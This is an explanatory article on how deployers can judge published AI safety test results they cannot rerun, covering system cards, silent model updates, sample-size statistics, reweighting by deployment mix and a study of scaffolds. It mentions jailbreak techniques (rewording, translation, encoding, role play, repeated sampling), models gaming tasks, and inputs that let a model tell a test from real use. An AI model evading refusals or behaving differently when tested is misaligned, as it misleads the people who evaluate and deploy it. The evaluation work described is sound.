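# Presenting AI safety test results to deployers who cannot repeat the tests

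## Why a deployer usually cannot repeat a safety test

An AI safety test examines how an AI model behaves in situations where harm is possible, such as when a user asks it for help with a crime or when a web page it reads contains an attacker's hidden instructions. The developer, the organisation that trains a model and supplies it to others, runs many of these tests before release. Government institutes, specialist companies and independent researchers run others. Whoever runs a test is its evaluator. When it releases a model, the developer usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests, their results and the model's known limits.

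Some readers of system cards are deployers, organisations that use a model in their own product or workflow. A deployer has to decide whether a model is safe enough for a particular job, and the published figures may be its most detailed evidence. It can seldom check them, because rerunning a test requires the test conditions, meaning everything the evaluator fixed: the model version and its settings, the prompts, any tools and safeguards, the inputs, and the rule for scoring the answers. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs or screening outputs. Developers share only some of the test conditions, partly for good reasons.

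### One figure, from the test to a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the kind of figure deployers look for. Anthropic ran most of the card's tests in-house. To get this figure, it gave the model single prompts that were harmful or clearly broke the company's usage policy, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted a response as harmless if it did not further the requested harm. Opus 5 gave harmless responses 96.34% of the time on the bare API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, and 98.54% of the time on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product.

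Those figures correspond to unsafe response rates of 3.66% and 1.46%, a difference of two and a half times for one model on one kind of test. Anthropic attributes the difference to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before every conversation, which on claude.ai include safety instructions. The system prompt may explain most of the difference, but the API figure also averages runs with the model's "thinking" mode on and off, while on claude.ai the mode is always on. A strictly controlled test varies one factor, compares the result against a baseline and repeats the trial often enough to estimate a rate, so it would have held the thinking mode fixed too. Both figures also exclude the real-time probes and later monitoring that Anthropic applies in production, so neither is quite the rate that a user would encounter.

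Anthropic then printed the figure in a table, with a margin of error. Someone working for a deployer reads it next. The section around the table does not give the prompts, the number of prompts or the grading instructions. For the method, Anthropic refers readers to the card for another model, Claude Sonnet 5.

Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on a commercial model. Customers will have long conversations with it in several languages, and it can open their records. The insurer's risk team reads in the developer's system card that 0.8% of responses were unsafe. Based partly on that figure, the team has to decide whether the assistant may go live and with what limits.

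The insurer is made up, but a real test produced a similar number. In the same table, Claude Sonnet 5 gave harmless responses 99.20% of the time on claude.ai, which leaves 0.8% unsafe. On the bare API, the unsafe share was 3.35%, about four times as high. An insurer would build on the API and write its own system prompt, so neither figure describes its product. Anthropic tested seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), but not Spanish or German. Every prompt in the set was a harmful request, which few claimants make. How many unsafe responses a 0.8% rate would produce in practice therefore depends on the insurer's deployment mix, the shares of different kinds of input that its system receives.

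### What the insurer would need for a rerun

A deployer would first need the model that was tested. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and they also keep "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. Anthropic used the final snapshot of Opus 5 for most of its tests, but attacked its cyber safeguards on an earlier snapshot and measured the model's ability to run influence campaigns on a helpful-only version. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that OpenAI's cyber results for GPT-6 Astra come from a special form of access, "not the default production configuration". A developer has good reason not to sell a version without safeguards to a deployer such as an insurer, since it could be misused.

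Some outside evaluators get more access than deployers do. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors the following month, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, saved model versions and evaluation data among the things they may see. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from one of the four, Apollo Research, on grounds of security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. In *An update on independent evaluators*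 (2026), Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the information to evaluators and has them publish evidence and conclusions. These evaluations give the insurer a useful second opinion, but it cannot rerun them either.

A deployer may also lack the test questions, because publishing them can cause harm and spoil the test. Prompts that draw dangerous answers out of a model are useful to people who want those answers. And as CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains, a model that has seen the questions before the test gets an artificially high score, a problem that evaluators call contamination. OpenAI had this concern about ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, on which Astra scored 100%. OpenAI then built an internal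 test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. This test is probably a better measurement, but it is certainly harder for an outsider to check.

Developers also revise their tests between models. Anthropic warns that its figures for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it routinely updates the evaluation. In the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported 98.76% harmless responses from tests in English only. The 96.34% for Opus 5 comes from a different test, so the lower figure does not show that the models are getting worse.

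Another missing piece is the scaffold, the software around the model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) notes that model cards leave it out. To repeat Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, an outsider would also need a persona, an older Claude model and a rubric. Anthropic's policy experts write the persona, with aims and tactics, and the older model plays it in conversation with the model under test. The rubric, which is specific to the risk area, is used to judge whether the model behaved appropriately throughout. These tests are the closest to the insurer's long claims conversations.

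### Models that change behind the interface

Even if the insurer had the whole test, it could not be sure of running it on the same model. Companies call a commercial model by name, and the provider may switch that name to newer versions over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and interfaces of nine developers. Seven published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic tied its safety report to a fixed version that a customer can call. It did so only partly, because some of its figures are the highest values across several internal snapshots. None of the developers gave outsiders a way to verify that the model being served is the model in the report.

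Their worked example is OpenAI's GPT-5. The system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and nothing in the card links the two. DeepSeek served a succession of models under one unchanged name over nineteen months. A single rater did the scoring and a co-author audited it against the evidence, so the exact totals are somewhat uncertain. The zeros look more reliable because the researchers searched for counterexamples to each. They also found a technical solution at the hosting company Replicate, which labels each deployed model with a code computed from its contents so that a customer can later confirm it is calling the same one.

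AI services sometimes change without notice, more often at some providers than at others. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider's address) for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its possible first words. A lasting shift in those probabilities means that something has changed. They flagged 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI and 34 in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which many companies host. Their table implies roughly one change per endpoint per year at the hosting companies that mainly serve such models, and about a quarter of that rate at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure combined. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and two of the providers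 that the researchers asked about suspected changes declined to give details. A deployer using a dated version from a large developer therefore faces less risk of unannounced change than one using a cheap host.

When a model changes, its results can shift substantially. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, a 2026 paper that followed GPT models' predictions of material properties for eighteen months, records a shift of nearly half a unit in prediction error within one day, after an endpoint change. Providers sometimes withdraw models altogether. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, compared eight models and found ten weeks later that the provider had withdrawn four of them, so nobody can now run the study as he specified it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions that professional evaluators also face updates during a test that invalidate earlier results, and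 providers that switch to weaker models under heavy load without notice.

A developer's contract terms may also limit testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Most of these clauses concern competing products, so an insurer checking its own claims assistant seems an unlikely target, but its lawyers will want to read them.

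The last obstacle is cost, most of which is for expert time. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that asking a model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour for a year would cost $332 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. By contrast, Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that Anthropic hired to attack Opus 5's safeguards, spent roughly 100 hours on the work. Specialists also don't always get the time they need. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed on five business days with Astra before release and received four. Under a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, such testing often needs 20 or more business days.

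### Would a rerun settle the matter?

If the developer gave the insurer everything, the insurer could rerun the test to see whether it gives the same result, which is called replication. It might not, because models often answer identical requests differently. Providers usually build some randomness into the choice of each word, and other requests on the server can shift the calculation slightly. Sarkar asked eight models to extract the structure of the same prompts several times. For 72% of the prompt-model pairs, the repeated runs did not all return the same set of elements. When he resampled the prompts to see how firm his ranking of the models was, the worst model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the best stayed first in only 68%. The study was small, with 22 prompts in the main comparison, and it did not concern safety. It still suggests that a difference of a few tenths of a point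 between two system cards may be a weak reason to choose one model over the other.

Replicating a result does not show that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its evaluator claims. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and when Sarkar checked his models against annotated answers, the most consistent were not reliably the most accurate. Validity is a particular problem for safety tests because, as CSET notes, many of them measure stand-ins for the risk. To test for bioweapons risk, for example, evaluators check whether the model supplies relevant information or shortens the planning. Suppose the insurer's 0.8% counts responses that further a harm the user has asked for. It would not cover the assistant opening the wrong record and reading one customer's medical history to another, because nobody asked for anything harmful.

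External validity is whether a result holds for inputs, users and settings outside the test. A result transfers to a deployer when it holds in that deployer's setting. In the child safety tests reported in the card for Opus 5, the model, accessed through the API, gave harmless responses to all the harmful single prompts but behaved appropriately throughout in only 86% of the longer conversations. The two measures differ, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much longer conversations reduce safety, but an insurer whose users have long conversations with the model should not rely on a single-prompt score.

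Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a system to several interacting systems adds new sources of variation. The insurer took the first of those steps when it connected a model to its records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) also warns that traditional tests before release may correlate poorly with behaviour in use, though its purpose is to recommend an alternative.

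None of them takes this as a reason to ignore the results. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates models, called the field's transparency "quite poor" but still counted evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on safety. As an example of a finding he trusts, Mallen told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not doing so for some very long-term goal beyond it. That broad finding may well apply to a claims assistant. A rate of 0.8% is much narrower, and the insurer has more work to do before it can apply that rate to its own assistant.

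## What must hold for a test result to carry over

The insurer wants to know whether the published rate of 0.8% applies to its own assistant. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three conditions an evaluation must meet before anyone can infer a model's behaviour in deployment from its test results. The sample must be large enough to separate real differences from chance. The test inputs must represent the inputs the system will receive in deployment. The model's good behaviour must also extend beyond the test items, so that a pass reflects a general tendency to avoid harm rather than a habit of refusing certain phrasings.

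Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, presents these as minimum requirements for any inference from a sample to a population. Medical trials must meet them too. Sample size is the easiest to check, because a reader needs only the counts and some arithmetic.

### How much a sample can show

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 83. Another 100 requests of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. Clopper and Pearson's exact method for such counts, published in 1934, gives about 74% to 90%. If a rival model refuses 88 of the same 100 requests, that is weak evidence that it is safer. With 1,000 requests and an 83% refusal rate, the interval would be about 81% to 85%, or about a third as wide.

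If the true failure rate is p, the chance that a safety test of n independent trials finds no failures is (1 − p)^n. The value of p at which this chance drops to 5% is a reasonable upper bound on the failure rate, and for large n it is close to 3/n. Zero failures in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so the upper bound after zero failures is 0.57%, or one response in 174.

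Kaur compared the sizes of eight public test suites with the sample sizes that two kinds of claim require. An evaluator can claim that the harm rate is below 1% after seeing no failures on 299 prompts, because a model with a true rate of 1% would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts without a failure, and none of the suites is that large. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would complete AdvBench with no failures 59% of the time.

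Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench the chance is 23%, and with the largest of the eight suites, which has 2,100 prompts, it is 59%. These figures depend only on the size of each suite and the harm rates Kaur assumed. One of the suites measures whether models refuse harmless requests, so the comparison does not rank the suites by quality.

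Kaur's calculations also show that clean results can be substantial evidence. Suppose a reader is unsure whether a model's harm rate is 1% or half that. Zero failures in 520 prompts should cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. For harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for harms that rare.

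All of this assumes that the trials are independent. Evaluators often write prompts in families, from a template or as paraphrases of one another, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

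Evaluators can also count the wrong unit. In its card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, and a deployer would rather know the rate per response. Nobody can calculate that rate from the card, because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. In nine developer documents from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

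A confidence interval does not allow for scoring errors, and a larger sample does not correct the bias they cause. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a measured failure rate includes both the real failures that the scorer catches and the safe responses that it flags by mistake. When real failures are rare, the mistakes can outnumber them. If the insurer's true rate is 0.8%, and an automated scorer catches 90% of unsafe responses but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, the measured rate will be 1.7%. Scoring errors can also distort comparisons. In an example from the same paper, two systems both fail half the time and the scorer is right about 80% of each system's outputs, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the scorer makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems.

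### From one attempt to many

A failure rate usually describes a single attempt, but an attacker can try again and a popular product answers thousands of people. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 63% over 100 attempts.

Evaluators can draw badly wrong conclusions if they compare success rates without checking how many attempts each method was given. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. One scored 89% and the other 31%, but the higher-scoring method collected 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for scoring, while the other collected only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance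 of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

They also asked Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times each, with no jailbreak but with the randomness turned up. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the questions. An earlier study with a different scorer had reported 31% with one attempt per question. Deployers therefore need to know how many attempts a system card's attack success rate covers.

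The formula can also overstate the risk, because p is often an average over very different requests. Suppose a model's 1% failure rate comes from one request in 100 that always gets a harmful answer and 99 that never do. An attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. If the attacker picks at random for each of the 100 tries, the chance is again 63%. To know which figure applies, the evaluator has to run each prompt several times and report how the failures are spread across prompts. This may not take many runs. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a statistical model of that spread used five trials per task and closely tracked results from 80.

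Testing may miss the worst inputs that a large deployment will receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. They estimate the probability of a bad response to each test query, including queries that have not yet produced one, then fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer could use such a forecast to decide whether to fix a rare failure before release. The insurer could not rely on it directly, because the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

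### Which inputs the result describes

An evaluator who reports a model's score may mean its performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, or on all potential questions similar to them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

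The average score can estimate the model's performance on the fixed test questions or on the wider class they were drawn from, but the uncertainty differs. If only the fixed questions matter, the uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency between runs, and an evaluator can reduce it by running each question more times. If the wider class matters, the uncertainty also comes from which questions happened to be in the test, and more runs of the same questions can't remove that part.

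Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks, covering difficult science questions, a range of reasoning tasks and questions in several languages. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, uses the science benchmark to compare accuracy on the fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) with accuracy on the wider class of questions (generalized accuracy). The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The simplest way to calculate a margin of error, which treats each question's score as one independent observation, gave unnecessarily wide intervals for benchmark accuracy but valid ones for generalized accuracy.

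The researchers also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how difficult each question is and how capable each AI model is. These narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy but required extra assumptions about the data. They also separated two sources of variation that are combined in an average. A set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on both of two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other asking whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions. A deployer could perhaps work around variation between questions by keeping the hard ones away from the model, but inconsistent answers to the same question are harder to work around.

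These tests measured knowledge and reasoning, but the same distinction applies to a rate of unsafe responses. The insurer should want generalized accuracy, or its safety equivalent, rather than fixed-test accuracy. Even that may not be enough, because the wider class consists of questions like those in the benchmark, and the people who wrote the benchmark probably didn't have insurance claims in mind.

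Kaur tried to measure how far benchmarks are from real use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Under two methods of representing text as numbers, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as strongly as they resembled the user queries. This is unsurprising, since most people do not ask chatbots for help committing crimes. The finding is a reason not to read the benchmarks' failure rates as rates for ordinary use, but it does not show that they are poor tests of resistance to attack. Kaur acknowledges that a set of harmful requests could be far from ordinary conversation and close to real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

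### Reweighting the insurer's figure

If the developer reports failure rates for different types of input, a deployer can adjust the total to its own deployment mix. The types must be defined so that every input belongs to exactly one of them. The probability that a randomly chosen input belongs to a given type and also leads to a failure is the type's share of inputs, s, multiplied by the failure rate within that type, f. Because no input belongs to two types, the overall risk is the sum of these products:

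R = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

To get its overall figure, the developer multiplies the failure rate for each kind of conversation by that kind's share of the test, then adds the results. The deployer can get its own figure by keeping the failure rates and replacing the test's shares with those of its deployment. Suppose the developer's 0.8% came from a test made up mostly of single questions in English, while the insurer expects many long conversations and many customers who write in other languages.

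| Type of input | Failure rate | Share of test | Contribution to test figure | Share at insurer | Contribution to insurer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn English | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45% | 20% | 0.10% |
| Long conversations | 3% | 5% | 0.15% | 50% | 1.50% |
| Other languages | 4% | 5% | 0.20% | 30% | 1.20% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.80% | 100% | 2.80% |

The insurer's estimate is three and a half times the published figure, although the model and its failure rate on each type of input are the same.

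The new estimate is also much less certain. If the developer scored 2,000 responses, only 100 came from long conversations, with three failures, and another 100 from other languages, with four. The 95% interval for the long conversations alone runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. These two types of input make up 80% of the insurer's mix, while the other 1,800 responses cover only the remaining 20%. The margin of error on the 2.8% is therefore about two percentage points either way, roughly five times the margin on the original 0.8%.

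Like the 0.8%, the 2.8% is a rate per harmful request. If one request in 100 to the claims assistant is harmful, the insurer should expect about 28 unsafe responses to harmful requests in every 100,000 responses, compared with 8 at the published rate. Ordinary requests are another type with their own failures, but the developer's test did not cover them, so the insurer has no failure rate for them to include in the sum.

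The method also fails if the developer publishes only the total. Even if the risk team knew what share of the test each type made up, it could only calculate upper and lower limits on the insurer's risk. If every failure had occurred in long conversations, the failure rate there would be 16% and the insurer's risk would be 8%. If every failure had occurred in single-turn English, the insurer's risk would be about 0.18%. The published total of 0.8% is compatible with any risk between these two, which is a strong argument for reporting rates by type.

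Overlapping types cause a different error. A long conversation in Spanish belongs to two rows of the table. The team could assign it to one of them, but the combination may be riskier than either row's rate indicates. It would be better to use four types, for short and long conversations in English and in other languages, each with its own rate. Each type would then have fewer test responses, and reweighting cannot supply a rate for any type that has none.

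Finally, the calculation is correct only if the failure rates, such as 3% for long conversations, are the same in the insurer's deployment as in the test. The insurer's system prompt and tools may change them, as the gap between Opus 5's results on the API and on claude.ai suggests.

### Why the two settings differ

Demographers have reweighted rates in this way for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when it is justified. They study "transportability", which is whether researchers can measure a causal effect by experiment in one population and then calculate it for another that they can only observe. The insurer wants to transfer a failure rate, not a causal effect, but much of the reasoning is the same.

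Their first example is a treatment trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect separately for each age group. New York's population is older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the effect in New York is the average of the Los Angeles effects, weighted by each age group's share of New York's population. This is the insurer's formula with age groups in place of input types.

In the next example, the researchers have recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is related to age, which does affect their response. Suppose the two cities have the same mix of ages, but New Yorkers acquire their language skills earlier. The shares at each level of proficiency will differ between the cities, but the overall effect of the treatment will be the same, so reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error.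 If New Yorkers are older instead, making no adjustment would be an error. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ. For this reason, Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion".

The insurer's category of long conversations might have the same problem. If the developer produced its long test conversations by having a persistent attacker try to wear the model down, the 3% failure rate would reflect the attacker's persistence as well as the conversations' length. Claimants have long conversations because their claims are complicated, so the 3% could overstate how often the model would fail with them. The risk team needs to know how the developer produced the test conversations before it uses the rate.

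In a third example, the treatment can change which category a person falls into, as with a biological marker of disease. The correct weights are then the shares that would occur under the treatment in the new population. Conversation length is a similar category, because an assistant that asks many clarifying questions makes conversations longer. The insurer might therefore get the wrong deployment shares from its old call-centre records, and would do better to measure them with the assistant running.

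Pearl and Bareinboim record these judgements in a selection diagram, which shows the causes at work and marks each one that might operate differently in the two populations. An unmarked cause is assumed to work the same way in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) addresses how to decide, for any such diagram, whether the populations have enough in common to permit a transfer. If the insurer's setting differed only in its mix of inputs, reweighting would be enough. If the insurer's system prompt or tools also change how often the model fails on a given type of input, the team cannot simply reuse the developer's rates and will need some measurements of its own. The diagram does not show which of these is true, but it makes the assumption explicit enough for someone to challenge.

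### Robustness beyond the test items

A model could do well on a representative sample of familiar requests and still fail when someone rewords one of them. Kaur distinguishes behavioural safety, which is the refusal of specific formulations, from structural safety, which is a robust tendency to avoid the harm itself. Most of the evidence that a model can have the first without the second comes from other researchers, who have got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role play. Kaur recommends that evaluators show a result is robust by reporting how consistently the model responds to reworded versions of each request, and how well it resists families of attack that the developer had not seen. Kaur thinks METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic already address this condition more directly than they address sample size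 or the choice of inputs.

Skilled attackers who adapt their approach can test robustness better than a fixed list of prompts. Their failure to break a model is stronger evidence of safety when the attack is much more likely to succeed against unsafe models than safe ones. Kaur illustrates this with a hypothetical campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure of this campaign is as much evidence of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 benchmark prompts for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, even five failures provide less evidence than that. An evaluator could estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model known to have the dangerous capability, but Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a figure.

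The campaign must also count as a single trial, however many prompts it contains. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, they are not 100 independent tests. Kaur considers counting them as independent the most likely way for an evaluator to exaggerate the evidence.

### When the test rarely includes the dangerous case

Most evaluators run black-box tests, in which they send inputs to a model and observe its outputs without examining its internal workings. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly these tests can mislead when dangerous inputs are rare in testing but common in use. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that its makers have rarely tested in snow. A customer in a snowy region uses it in snow on nearly every trip.

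An example with two cars shows how the proof works. The cars behave identically on clear roads, but only one is safe in snow. If one test drive in 1,000 takes place in snow, 100 random drives have a 90% chance of including no snow. When they include none, the two cars' test records look the same, so the evaluator has to give both the same estimate of risk, and that estimate will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

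Srivastava defines deployment risk as a reweighting sum over two types of input, those that trigger the unsafe behaviour and those that do not. Let ε be the share of triggers in the test, δ their share in deployment, L the difference in average harm between the two types, and m the number of tests. For at least one of the two models, the expected error in the evaluator's estimate must be at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where (1 − ε)^m is the chance that the test includes no triggers. Suppose one test drive in 1,000 is in snow, but the customer always drives in snow and the unsafe car always fails there. After 100 random test drives, the expected error is still at least about 23 percentage points. The evaluator would need about 3,000 drives to have a 95% chance of including even one in snow.

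Srivastava also considers an evaluator who chooses each test based on earlier results, and scatters the triggers at random so that every choice has the same small chance of finding one. But these triggers are, on average, just as rare in deployment, and the guaranteed error shrinks to less than a quarter of ε. To make triggers common in deployment but practically impossible for an adaptive evaluator to find, Srivastava has to use cryptography. The deployment environment then holds a secret key that the evaluator lacks, which is a much more unusual situation than a car in the snow.

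The easiest assumption to dispute is that the evaluator knows nothing about deployment. A carmaker knows that some of its customers drive in snow and can test its cars in those conditions. If the cars failed on 1% of drives in snow, about 300 such drives would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Similarly, the insurer knows which languages its customers speak and can ask for results in those languages or do its own testing in them.

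Safe and unsafe models are also unlikely to behave identically on every input that is not a trigger. A car that cannot cope with snow will probably show some weakness in sleet or heavy rain, and a careful tester may notice. Srivastava offers an extension for partial leakage of this kind, but the extension as stated still requires identical behaviour outside the triggers. Srivastava also states that the proofs concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The result is harder to dismiss for triggers that nobody has thought to look for, including any cue that lets a model distinguish a test from real use.

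## Controlled tests and how much their conditions change the result

The insurer's system prompt, tools and scaffold could all change how often the model fails, and reweighting cannot correct for that. An evaluator can measure the effect of one of them by running a controlled test that changes nothing else.

In a controlled test, the evaluator fixes the inputs and the scoring rule before counting failures, so the test produces a failure rate. That rate can be compared with the rate for another model or set-up given the same inputs, and if only one condition differed, that condition probably caused any difference between the rates. A handful of striking examples can't provide a rate or support such comparisons. If a second team builds the test independently and gets a similar answer, the result is less likely to be due to luck or a quirk of the first team's software.

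This control makes tests less realistic. Many evaluators use multiple-choice questions because software can score them, but claimants do not give an insurer's assistant a list of answers to choose from. Evaluators also leave out features that real products have. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University compared several ways of running the same models. He left out document retrieval because with it he could not have distinguished a fault in the scaffold from the effect of a malicious document. An insurer's assistant would almost certainly retrieve documents.

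### Six models in four set-ups

Gringras tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in the versions available in February 2026. He used four safety benchmarks:

- BBQ has 800 multiple-choice questions about short passages that invite a stereotyped answer. Some passages do not contain the answer, and the model should then choose "unknown".
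- TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods.
- The sycophancy benchmark has 500 opinion questions in which the user's own views are plain. It measures how often the model resists choosing the answer the user would like.
- The refusal benchmark combines two sets, XSTest and OR-Bench. It has 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse.

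Each model answered the same questions in four set-ups. In the baseline, the model answered in one direct call. In the second, called ReAct, it could alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the third, a copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the model could then revise it once. In the fourth, called map-reduce and common in business software, the model split the task into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answered them, and a final call combined the answers.

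Gringras preregistered the experiment by publicly filing his hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Preregistration makes it harder for a researcher to try many analyses and report the most striking one. He also decided in advance to treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct calls if its effect was reliably smaller than two percentage points.

He collected 62,808 responses and discarded 2,696. Most of those discarded were 2,000 sycophancy answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so even a carefully controlled test can include the wrong model. In the remaining 60,112 responses, the models gave the safe answer 75.9% of the time with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The map-reduce loss was 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure for every 14 questions. ReAct and the critic were equivalent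 to direct calls under the two-point margin.

That equivalence holds only for the average. The changes on each benchmark, in percentage points, were often larger:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusal) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

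The critic lowered the models' scores on the bias test by 7.6 points, though gains elsewhere offset most of the loss. The loss came on questions whose passage contained the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A further experiment suggests that the review instructions were the cause. Gringras changed only those instructions and kept the number of calls the same. A chain with minimal instructions moved each model's BBQ score by less than four points, but instructions to look aggressively for bias lowered all six models' scores, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22 points (Mistral). The models had started to answer "unknown" when the passage gave the answer. If an insurer adds an AI reviewer with strict instructions, its assistant could likewise hesitate to state what is plainly in the customer's file.

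A better score can also hide a problem. Map-reduce improved the refusal results partly because GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of harmless requests instead of 57.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%.

### What map-reduce left out

To find out why map-reduce did so badly, Gringras recorded the input to each call. Of 150 tasks that the models split up, 75 arrived with visible answer options, but the options appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, three of 148 to the second and five of 125 to the third. The workers were therefore almost always answering open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had not seen.

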